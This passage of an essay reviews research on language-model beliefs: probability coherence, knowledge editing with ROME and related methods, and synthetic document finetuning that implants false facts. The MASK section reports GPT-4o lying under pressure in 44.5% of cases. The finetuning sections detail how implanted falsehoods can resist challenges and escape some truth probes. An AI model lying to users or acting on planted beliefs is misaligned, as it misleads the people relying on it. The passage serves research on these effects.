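Smolin and Wilder also gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. If a model's likelihood judgements and decisions came from different states, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference. This is some of the best evidence for the single-state reading, though developers have little reason to train a model's direct answers on these subjects. The same analysis would be more informative for the choice between transgender and cisgender patients, where models' statements and appointments disagreed.

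High concordance could also come from the evidence in the cases. Any competent reader would judge a 70-year-old with diabetes to be at greater risk than a healthy 25-year-old, so two doctors who had never met could predict each other's decisions fairly well without sharing a belief state. A useful control would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's probabilities. If that worked nearly as well as using the model's own probabilities, the evidence in the cases would explain much of the concordance.

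The prompts also told the models to reason before answering. A model could write down a rough probability each time and apply the rule to it, in which case its consistency would depend partly on that text.

### When equivalent choices get different answers

A model's decisions can be predictable without being sensible. A model that calls an event 60% likely should accept a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, since the bet is worthwhile at any probability above one third. If the model accepts such bets only when its belief exceeds 70%, it will turn this one down. Smolin and Wilder's equation can still predict the model's decisions perfectly, because the threshold in the equation is estimated separately for each prompt.

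Smolin and Wilder compared the estimated thresholds with the ones in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the instructions however they were worded. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to say "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent decision about costs. Smolin and Wilder conclude that these models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. A dislike of risk could also explain the reluctance to bet. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that ambiguity by telling models which preferences to act on and using tasks whose correct probabilities are known.

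### Branching a model after it has reasoned

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether these beliefs come from the weights or from the individual conversation. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model reasoned about the question five separate times without having to give a number. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. If the belief came only from the weights and the case, answers that shared a piece of reasoning should have been no more alike than other answers about the same case.

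Answers to the same case were considerably more alike when they followed the same piece of reasoning, and differences in reasoning accounted for about half of the variation among them. In a larger version of the experiment with all 16 prompts, the researchers could usually predict decisions better from likelihood judgements that followed the same reasoning than from ones that followed different reasoning. Judgements that followed different reasoning still helped, so a model's beliefs tend to be similar but not identical across separate conversations, and at least part of a belief forms as the model writes.

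### Probabilities that do not add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested consistency by a stricter standard, the rules of probability. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. A day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without being rainy, so coherent answers must satisfy

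$$P(\text{rainy}) + P(\text{cold and not rainy}) - P(\text{rainy or cold}) = 0$$

The models' answers typically summed to more than zero, as people's do. Sums that added and subtracted equal numbers of terms came out near zero, and sums that added more terms than they subtracted came out too high. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that psychologists had developed for people. It assumes a coherent underlying probability θ. A person, or a model, in effect draws *N* samples from it and then combines them with a prior expectation centred on one half. If *b* is the strength of that prior, the average answer is

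$$\frac{N\theta + b}{N + 2b}$$

With *N* = 8 and *b* = 1, every answer becomes 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for either. These are coherent, but the answers will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the sum 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 is 0.10 instead of zero.

One state could therefore produce incoherent answers. The data don't show that it does, because a model that ignored the question and always said 0.5 would produce the same general kind of error. Zhu and Griffiths found that repeated answers varied most when their average was near one half, which is consistent with both the sampling account and a rival account based on random noise.

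Zhu and Griffiths's result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because pulling every answer towards one half keeps the cases in the same order, and concordance depends only on order. The two studies also used different models and procedures. Zhu and Griffiths told their models to reply with only a number, so the models could not first work out how the events were related.

### Confidence and action

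The results in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) are harder to reconcile with a single degree of belief. The paper measured the confidence of seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then tested whether they acted on it.

In one experiment, models bet on real forecasting questions at market odds. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated or measured probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against that side more than half the time. Yet the direction of a model's bets stayed largely the same (a correlation of about 0.9) when the researchers changed how it should value money. This is the pattern to expect if one state governs the bets and another governs the probabilities.

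A misunderstanding about betting could also produce this inconsistency. If a model assigns an event a 70% probability and the market price implies 90%, the model should bet against the event, because by its own estimate the market has overpriced it. A model that simply bet on whatever it expected to happen would get this wrong every time. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but a fair coin favours neither side, so the check would not expose this mistake. Learning the market price could also change a model's belief, but if the model only moved part of the way towards the market, it should have made smaller bets rather than opposite ones.

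In one of the other two experiments, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool known to be reliable. They should have searched more often when they were less confident. Most did to a moderate degree, but for some models the relationship between confidence and searching was close to zero. In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and kept others they were not confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best in this experiment, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

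Pal and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that their measures of confidence may miss whatever the model acts on, which is plausible because the measures gave different results. Confidence estimated from repeated answers matched the models' actions better than stated confidence did (0.61 compared with 0.36, where 1 is perfect), although the two were about equally well calibrated. The second is that a model may have no fixed confidence and may work it out differently for each task.

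Another possibility is that the model has a fairly stable belief, but other learned habits also affect what it does. For example, a user's objection can lead the model to agree, whatever it believes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar habit, in which models kept answering questions even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. They would have lost less by following a simple rule based on their own stated confidence, so they had useful information about their uncertainty but mostly did not act on it.

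*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a gap between belief and action in strategic games, even when a model has already stated its estimate. A probe could also decode the relevant information from the layers where the model formed its action, which the paper interprets as evidence that the information was available but unused. Smolin and Wilder's high scores may therefore depend on their tasks requiring little beyond judging the case and applying a rule.

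### Consistency checks in the MASK benchmark

An inconsistent answer can also be a lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had to establish what a model believes in order to distinguish lies from mistakes. They defined its belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They asked the model each factual question three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they added two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief on the matter.

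Larger models passed these checks more often, which Ren and colleagues see as support for attributing beliefs to models. But asking the same question three times is a weak test, since a strong association will produce the same answer each time. The indirect questions are a harder test. Larger models have also learned more facts, and a model that hasn't learned a fact is likely to give contradictory answers about it, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge rather than from better connections between beliefs.

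The researchers then put the models in situations that gave them a reason to say something false, such as drafting a statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. GPT-4o contradicted the answer it had given when asked neutrally in 44.5% of cases. Afterwards they asked it, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time. Given GPT-4o's overall rates of lying and honesty, a model that confessed every time would have matched in only about 67% of cases. GPT-4o could therefore often selectively reject answers it had just generated.

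If a prompt gives a model a reason to contradict its other answers, the contradiction is poor evidence that the model has two separate states. A person keeping a secret may also give conflicting answers while holding only one belief. Researchers who find that a model's answers conflict need to check whether one of the prompts gave it such a reason.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

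These results are consistent with the reversal curse, because Smolin and Wilder supplied most of the evidence about each case in the prompt. Models can easily reverse a sentence they have just read but have trouble reversing facts they learned in training. A model could therefore score 0.95 for concordance on kidney patients and still be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Researchers could combine the two methods by training a model on sentences about Barrington's film that always put her name first, then offering it some bets and decisions that mention her and others that mention only the film. If the answers within each set were consistent but neither set predicted the other, the model would have something like a separate belief for each cue rather than one belief covering both.

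Even a perfect prediction would not show how the network stores the fact, because *z* only summarises behaviour. The network might hold one representation, keep several copies that usually agree, or work out the answer each time. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the weights and see which answers change.

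## Editing single facts in a model's weights

Suppose researchers change a model's weights so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". If they have changed a belief, the model's answers to related questions should change too. It should send visitors to Italy and list the tower among the sights of Rome instead of those of Paris. If they have changed only a link from the tower's name to a city, the model may say "Rome" but leave most of its related answers unchanged.

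Researchers call changing single facts in a model's weights *knowledge editing*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the part of the network involved in recalling a fact.

### Causal tracing

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward module* then transforms the vector at each token separately. To find out which parts matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" under three conditions:

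1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

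They repeat the third run for each token and layer in turn. The importance of an activation is the amount of probability that it restores to the correct answer *o*:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring the contribution of feed-forward modules recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

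Meng and colleagues conclude that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the recall happens at the end of the name, before the model has processed "is in downtown". The recall therefore can't depend on the rest of the prompt, and in this respect it resembles an association.

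### How ROME writes a new fact

The last step in a feed-forward module multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, *W*. ROME treats this matrix as a memory. The input vector is a *key*, **k**, which identifies the subject, and the output vector is a *value*, **v**, which carries the subject's properties, so that *W***k** ≈ **v**.

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers first need the tower's key. They run the model on about 50 texts that end in "The Eiffel Tower" but begin with different random words. Each time, they record the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the name, and the average of these vectors is the key **k**\*. Next they search for a value **v**\* that would make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" if the module produced it at that token. The search penalises values that change how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that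 the tower remains a tower. Then they replace *W* with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}^*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\mathbf{v}^* - W\mathbf{k}^*}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}^*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}^*}$$

Here *Ŵ* is the new matrix. The matrix *C* describes which keys usually occur, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled to the right size. The change is "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

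Multiplying *Ŵ* by **k**\* gives exactly **v**\*. For any other key **k**, the output moves by a fraction *c* of the same change:

$$\hat{W}\mathbf{k} - W\mathbf{k} = c\,(\mathbf{v}^* - W\mathbf{k}^*), \qquad c = \frac{\mathbf{k}^{*\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{k}^{*\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}^*}$$

The tower's own key has *c* = 1. If the Louvre's key had *c* = 0.1, the Louvre would get a tenth of the push towards Rome. The edit therefore has a strong effect only when the model computes a key like the tower's, which normally happens because the text names the tower.

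### What the edited model says about Paris

Meng and colleagues present ROME on their project page as a way to change a model's knowledge and not just its output. They count an edit as a change in knowledge if it carries over to other wordings and contexts and leaves other facts unchanged. They edited GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then treated the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travelling there from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when prompted about what was nearby.

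They then tested the method by editing 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL. After each edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one 100% of the time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ordinary further training on the new fact, it preferred the correct answer for those subjects only 40.4% of the time.

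The prompts that tested ROME's edits named the subject of the edited fact. Informal tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J, with only a few prompts for each edit, left the subject out. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still wrote about the Colosseum when asked about Rome's sights, and still included the tower among the sights of Paris. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits facts in only one direction, so changing a fact and its reverse takes two edits. Facts learned in ordinary training have the same limitation, known as the reversal curse.

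An edit can also fail to affect synonyms. Changing the model's answer about where "cheese" comes from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for it. This is weak evidence by itself, since GPT-2 learned mostly from English text and may hardly connect the two words. The effects on other cheeses are more informative. The "cheese" edit shifted the probabilities for words such as "cheddar" and "gouda", but an edit to "cheddar" seemed to shift the other cheeses even more, even though a new origin for cheddar need not apply to gouda, as a new origin for all cheese would. The change apparently spread to words with similar keys, whether or not it followed logically.

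Some edits affect answers about unrelated subjects. In another informal test of ROME, researchers edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then gave it a sentence about the Louvre followed by "Barack Obama is from". The model completed the sentence with "Rome".

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a benchmark of thousands of edits, to test the consequences of edits systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores below are for ROME on GPT-2 XL, except the score for other names, which is the lowest for any combination of model and method.

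| What the test checks | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Other names for the subject | Carminowe is the brother of Prince Roger Nelson. | at least 86.8% |
| Logical consequences | Prince is Carminowe's brother. | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new object | Carminowe's profession is now a profession of one of Prince's siblings. | 37.9% |
| Descriptions of the subject | Carminowe is the brother of the founder of Paisley Park Records. | 37.7% |
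| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother is the same person as before. | 37.6% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the low scores don't come from a lack of knowledge about the surrounding facts. Two other editing methods, MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, and MEND, which uses a second network to compute it, had similarly low scores. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model, method and set of edits.

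The models did much better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the false fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, this beat ROME by 29 points. LLaMA could draw many of the right conclusions from a fact in its prompt, so a general inability to reason doesn't explain why it failed to draw them after its weights were edited.

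Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. The models repeated their old answers in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases, whereas they should mostly have done so if every consequence had its own separate link that the edit left intact. In the other cases they gave a new wrong answer, wrote something unrelated, or avoided answering by using words such as "unknown", so the edit had often damaged related knowledge without updating it.

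Edits to facts about popular subjects had fewer of the right logical consequences. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on the test of these consequences for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a popular subject has more related facts that need to change.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, as ROME's success might suggest. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, they traced which layers carried the information and then edited the fact at nine different layers.

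An edit's success score was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8, for a score of 0.875. If an edit has to replace a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

The size of the tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, although for many facts the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

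Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that the network adds at other layers. So an edit that makes GPT-J say "Rome" may leave much of the information about Paris in place. Causal tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry a fact, but a successful edit doesn't prove that it does.

This also makes it harder to interpret cases where an edited model fails to apply the new fact to a related question. If the edit overrides the old fact on only one route through the network, a question processed along another route can still retrieve the old fact. The same failure would occur if the model had a separate association for each question.

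### Which consequences should follow

Most of these tests assume that researchers know what the edited model should say, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that they often don't. Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both could now be American, both Canadian, or both from another country, and the edit gives no reason to prefer any of these. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he could live in many other places. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and called it rock.

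Editing methods also usually receive only a prompt and the desired answer, without a source or context. A person told that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so, and whether the speaker means the famous tower or a restaurant with the same name. The right response depends on the person's other beliefs as well.

The Eiffel Tower edit has the same problem, because it doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower to Rome or built it there. If someone moved it last year, old photographs of Paris should still show it, and a history of the 1889 World's Fair should stay the same. If it was always in Rome, both the photographs and the history should change. A model that still connects the tower with Paris in some contexts therefore isn't necessarily inconsistent. But a model that lists the tower among the sights of Paris today is wrong in either case. A model is also wrong if it names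 Prince's new brother but doesn't recognize Prince as that man's sibling, because the relation holds in both directions.

Hase and colleagues add that even an edit that clearly fails has three possible explanations. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be imitating many different writers instead of holding beliefs of its own. In the last case, the edit doesn't specify which writer's beliefs should change.

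### Models trained on invented worlds

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on facts they have chosen. Hase and colleagues did so with a model of 83 million weights and a corpus in which some facts made others more likely, such as where people studied and what they did for a living. They used a statistical model of the same corpus to work out what the language model should conclude from each edit. For a person *s*, an occupation *j* and possible universities *u*, the calculation was

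$$P(j \mid s) = \sum_u P(j \mid u)\,P(u \mid s)$$

Suppose that 60% of one university's graduates become politicians, compared with 10% of another's. If an edited model assigns a 95% probability that someone attended the first and a 5% probability that she attended the second, it should assign a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.58, that she is a politician.

The edited model gave the new university in every case. When the edit should also have changed its answer about another fact, such as the person's occupation, it was right only 1% of the time. After one edit, it did not accept the sentence it had just learned when "is true" was added to the end.

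This standard of correctness is debatable too. The training corpus stated people's occupations directly, but the calculation predicted occupation only from education. Someone who has read several times that a woman is a film producer has little reason to doubt it after learning that she went to a different university. The small model had also failed to learn what words such as "not" mean before any edit, so it may never have had beliefs that an edit could revise coherently. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

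In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained models with 31 million weights on sentences made of number codes, in which one property of each subject always determined another. When they used ROME to change the first property, the edit worked every time, and the second property, which they hadn't targeted, changed with it in 90% of cases.

They also trained models on chains of facts that correspond to "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". When they changed Mary's employer, her home almost never changed, whichever editing method they used. The models had apparently memorised her home separately instead of inferring it from her employer. A model could learn about 120,000 subjects when their properties were unrelated, but only about 80,000 with these chains. If it had inferred where people lived from where they worked, the extra facts would have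 taken up almost no capacity.

In this case the editing method did not cause the failure, because the model made no inference that the edit could have affected. The result also casts doubt on a natural reading of RippleEdits, because a model that correctly answered a question about a fact's consequence before researchers edited the fact might have learned that answer directly instead of deriving it from the fact.

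### Whether newer editors do better

If ROME fails mainly because its method is crude, better methods should fix those failures without retraining the whole model. Many recent editing methods keep ROME's basic design, in which they start from a representation of the subject and make the model predict the new object after it (*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

The editor AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should not disturb other knowledge. *SUIT* (2025) reports AlphaEdit's results on 100 edits to popular subjects from the RippleEdits benchmark. AlphaEdit scored 100% on questions that used another name for the subject, 21% on logical consequences, and zero on questions that only described the subject, as in "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Comparisons between editors on this benchmark need care because each score covers only that editor's successful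 edits. In one set of experiments in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the number of successful edits ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested the editor AlphaEdit on three models with seven or eight billion weights, using questions that combine two facts. Accuracy was 30% to 58% when the question named the edited subject, and 2% to 12% when the model had to work out the subject first. The paper's own editor, LEGIBLE, reached 73% to 94% on questions that didn't name the subject. If other researchers can reproduce this result, the failure on those questions comes from how earlier editors write a fact, not from a fixed limit on what these models can infer.

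Part of the problem seems to be timing, which *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls "hopping too late". A model may identify "the founder of Paisley Park Records" as Prince only at a layer after the one that ROME edited, too late to use the new fact. Writing the fact into several layers nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, raising it by 15.5 points. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) instead edits the parts of the network involved in the reasoning. With ROME, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions about edited facts correctly but only 12.5% of questions that combined them with other facts. The new method reduced this gap from 49 points to about 25.

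Training can achieve more than any of these edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) had models compare, count and sort things using new facts. ROME averaged 27.5% and AlphaEdit 43.2%, while training on multi-step questions about stories that contained the facts reached 77.9%. Some of that gain may come from practice with such questions, but the model could at least learn to use the new facts to answer them.

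These improvements are evidence against the conclusion that language models can hold only isolated associations, but they don't show that a model had a single belief about each fact before the edit. Writing a fact into several layers might update one belief more completely, or it might create several new links, each used for a different kind of question. ROME's clearest result is that researchers can give a model an association that looks like knowledge whenever a prompt names the subject. Editing is a poor way to find out whether the model's original knowledge was any better connected than this association, because the edit damages that knowledge.

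## Training models on documents that assert false facts

An editor such as ROME changes a model's answer about one subject at a time. In pretraining, a model learns a fact from many different texts, along with other facts that fit it. *Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) imitates pretraining by training a model on thousands of documents, written by another language model, that treat a false claim as true. A claim learned this way can be far better connected to the model's other knowledge than an edited one, though some claims remain almost as isolated.

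### How synthetic document finetuning works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to teach models, among other things, that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They based their method on one that Rowan Wang and colleagues had published earlier that year. It has four steps:

1. *Describe a world.* The researchers start from several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
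2. *Write the documents.* A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and then revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. *Add ordinary web text.* The researchers mix in 40,000 web documents, because a model trained only on the synthetic ones brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.
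4. *Continue training.* They train a finished assistant on the mixture, using the next-token loss from pretraining.

Each synthetic document also begins with a short marker that is excluded from the training loss. The model still receives the marker as input, so it can learn to write about cake temperatures after the marker without learning to mention them everywhere.

The description in step 1 can also include what else should change if the false fact were true, which edits rarely do. For example, if the false fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description could include either a different length for the year or a reason it stays the same.

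### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measure the claim's generality, robustness and internal representation. The table shows how the main tests apply to the cake claim.

| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Practical task | Write code for a smart oven. |
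| Generality | Consequence | Describe the safety rules for hot equipment in a commercial bakery. |
| Generality | Rough estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot their ovens run. |
| Robustness | Sceptical instruction | Tell the model that its training included something false and that it should rely on common sense, then ask about cakes. |
| Robustness | Critique | Show it a text that recommends 450°F and ask what is false. |
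| Robustness | Debate | Have another model argue against 450°F for four turns. |
| Internal representation | Truth probe | Check whether a probe classifies "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false. |

They tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3 70B, grouped into four grades:

- *After-cutoff* claims concern events later than the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
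- *Before-cutoff* claims concern recent events that could have happened but did not, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- *Subtle* claims are technical errors that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- *Egregious* claims contradict basic knowledge, as the inverse cube law does.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and the weight editor AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence edits. Claude also judged whether the models' answers fitted the false claim or the truth. The scores leave out ambiguous answers, so they could miss some uncertainty.

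### Whether the model uses the claim elsewhere

SDF and prompting both did well on the tests of generality, although models applied the egregious claims less reliably in practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one part of a story without connecting it to the rest.

One false claim was that Elena Marconi, an invented researcher, had discovered that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Without mentioning Fibonacci, the researchers asked the models whether a finance degree should include more psychology. The SDF model recommended including more and cited Marconi's research. The AlphaEdit model gave general arguments on both sides and did not mention her theory.

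The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because these claims were whole stories, and AlphaEdit can only link a subject to an object. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding enough detail to identify it changes the representation of the subject that AlphaEdit relies on. Writing more versions of each edit did not reliably help.

SDF's advantage came largely from the variety of its documents, which showed the claim in many settings. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with the same number of paraphrases of the description, the models gave the false answer to direct questions about as often but applied the claim much less in the tests of generality.

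Models trained only on English documents gave the false answer as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as when asked in English.

### Whether the claim survives a challenge

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed abortion protections. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When they told the SDF model that its training had included something false and asked for the result, it still answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted and AlphaEdit models both correctly answered that it had failed.

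They also showed the models a false account of the vote, told them that another model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked them to find the error. The prompted model corrected the result and added that 59% had voted against the amendment. The SDF model made a confused objection about the abortion ban that followed and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model had evidently retained the true result while giving the false one.

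The SDF models do not seem to have been pretending either. When a false answer would have caused real harm, a model instructed to pretend gave it much less often than an SDF model did, at least for subtle and before-cutoff claims.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B and varied the length of its reasoning up to 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it still recalled the common advice of 350°F but endorsed 450°F.

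A belief should respond to good evidence, so resistance to argument isn't necessarily a sign of belief. When a simulated web search returned the true account, SDF models gave the false answer much less often. But a search result supporting the false claim changed the original model's answers about as much. The models apparently gave great weight to any authoritative source in the conversation, so these changes don't show that they could tell good evidence from bad.

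### Claims that conflict with what the model knows

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Taken alone, these two results would suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model believed the law.

The critique prompt may have influenced the result by indicating that the text contained something false, and an inverse cube law is an easy error to spot. But the same kind of prompt did not make the Kansas model reject its claim, so suggesting an error was not enough. The gravity model must also have kept the correct law in a form that the critique could bring out. This result fits the cue-bound claim, but it doesn't require that one state be a special kind of association and the other a belief, since the model could both reason with the false law and judge it.

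In a harder test, the researchers gave models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was correct. Again, neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious claims. Training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents was usually enough for false answers to appear, but more documents helped instill egregious claims. For one such claim, a model gave the false answer to open questions 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% after training on 2,000 documents repeated for the same number of steps.

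Slocum and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which claims the model would accept after SDF. Before training, they measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in SDF's success between claims (*r*² of about 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor.

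Training on documents that assert a false claim can lead a model to use the claim and maintain it when challenged, or to use it only in some settings. Much depends on how well the claim fits what the model has already learned. A false claim about one golfer's career contradicts little else, but the inverse square law is connected to so much of physics that 40,000 documents contradicting it may not replace it everywhere. Inconsistent answers can therefore be a sign of incomplete learning, and not necessarily of a lasting division between two kinds of state.

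### Truth probes and implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues first used an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 true and false answers to questions such as whether an airline is a company. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified both the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Most claims passed, except the most egregious ones.

Prompted claims did as well on this test as claims implanted by SDF, even though models often abandoned the prompted claims when challenged. The probe may have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation. If so, passing the test does little to show whether the model would keep treating the claim as true.

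For a stricter test, the researchers built *adversarial probes*, which learn from labelled examples of implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of these facts, then tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

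These probes exposed most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model's activations for the missed claims are linearly indistinguishable from its activations for genuine knowledge. The before-cutoff claims are better evidence for this, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted the after-cutoff ones. Many of the after-cutoff claims were also plausible to the model from the start, because they denied surprising real events, such as the fall of Syria's Assad regime. A different kind of probe, or one trained on examples of the same claim, might still detect a difference.

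A probe's success is also ambiguous because, as Slocum and colleagues caution, a model may represent an implanted claim differently without disbelieving it. They broke down one adversarial probe with a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates activations into features that people can try to interpret. Some features responded to false statements or hypothetical scenarios, which could indicate doubt. Others responded to things being normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents used words such as "unexpected" more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

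### Training on documents labelled as false

In a test similar to Rozin's with the "not poison" label, Slocum and colleagues labeled every training document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false details. These warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in less egregious ones.

The original model could easily identify the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but it still learned the claims. Whether the documents attributed the claims to a well-known institution, an invented one or none also made little difference.

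Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) resembles forming an association, because what the documents repeat matters more than whether the model has reason to trust them. But the model often draws inferences from the claims it learns this way and maintains them when challenged, as it would with beliefs. How a model learns a claim therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the claim becomes an association or a belief. Madva's test of sensitivity to logical form also gives a mixed result, since a model may ignore a "false" label during training yet reason correctly about the same label in a conversation.

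Slocum and colleagues prevented the effect by training a model on conversations in which its instructions stated that the claims were false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful behaviour. The approach was less effective with documents.

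### Damage to the distinction between real and invented things

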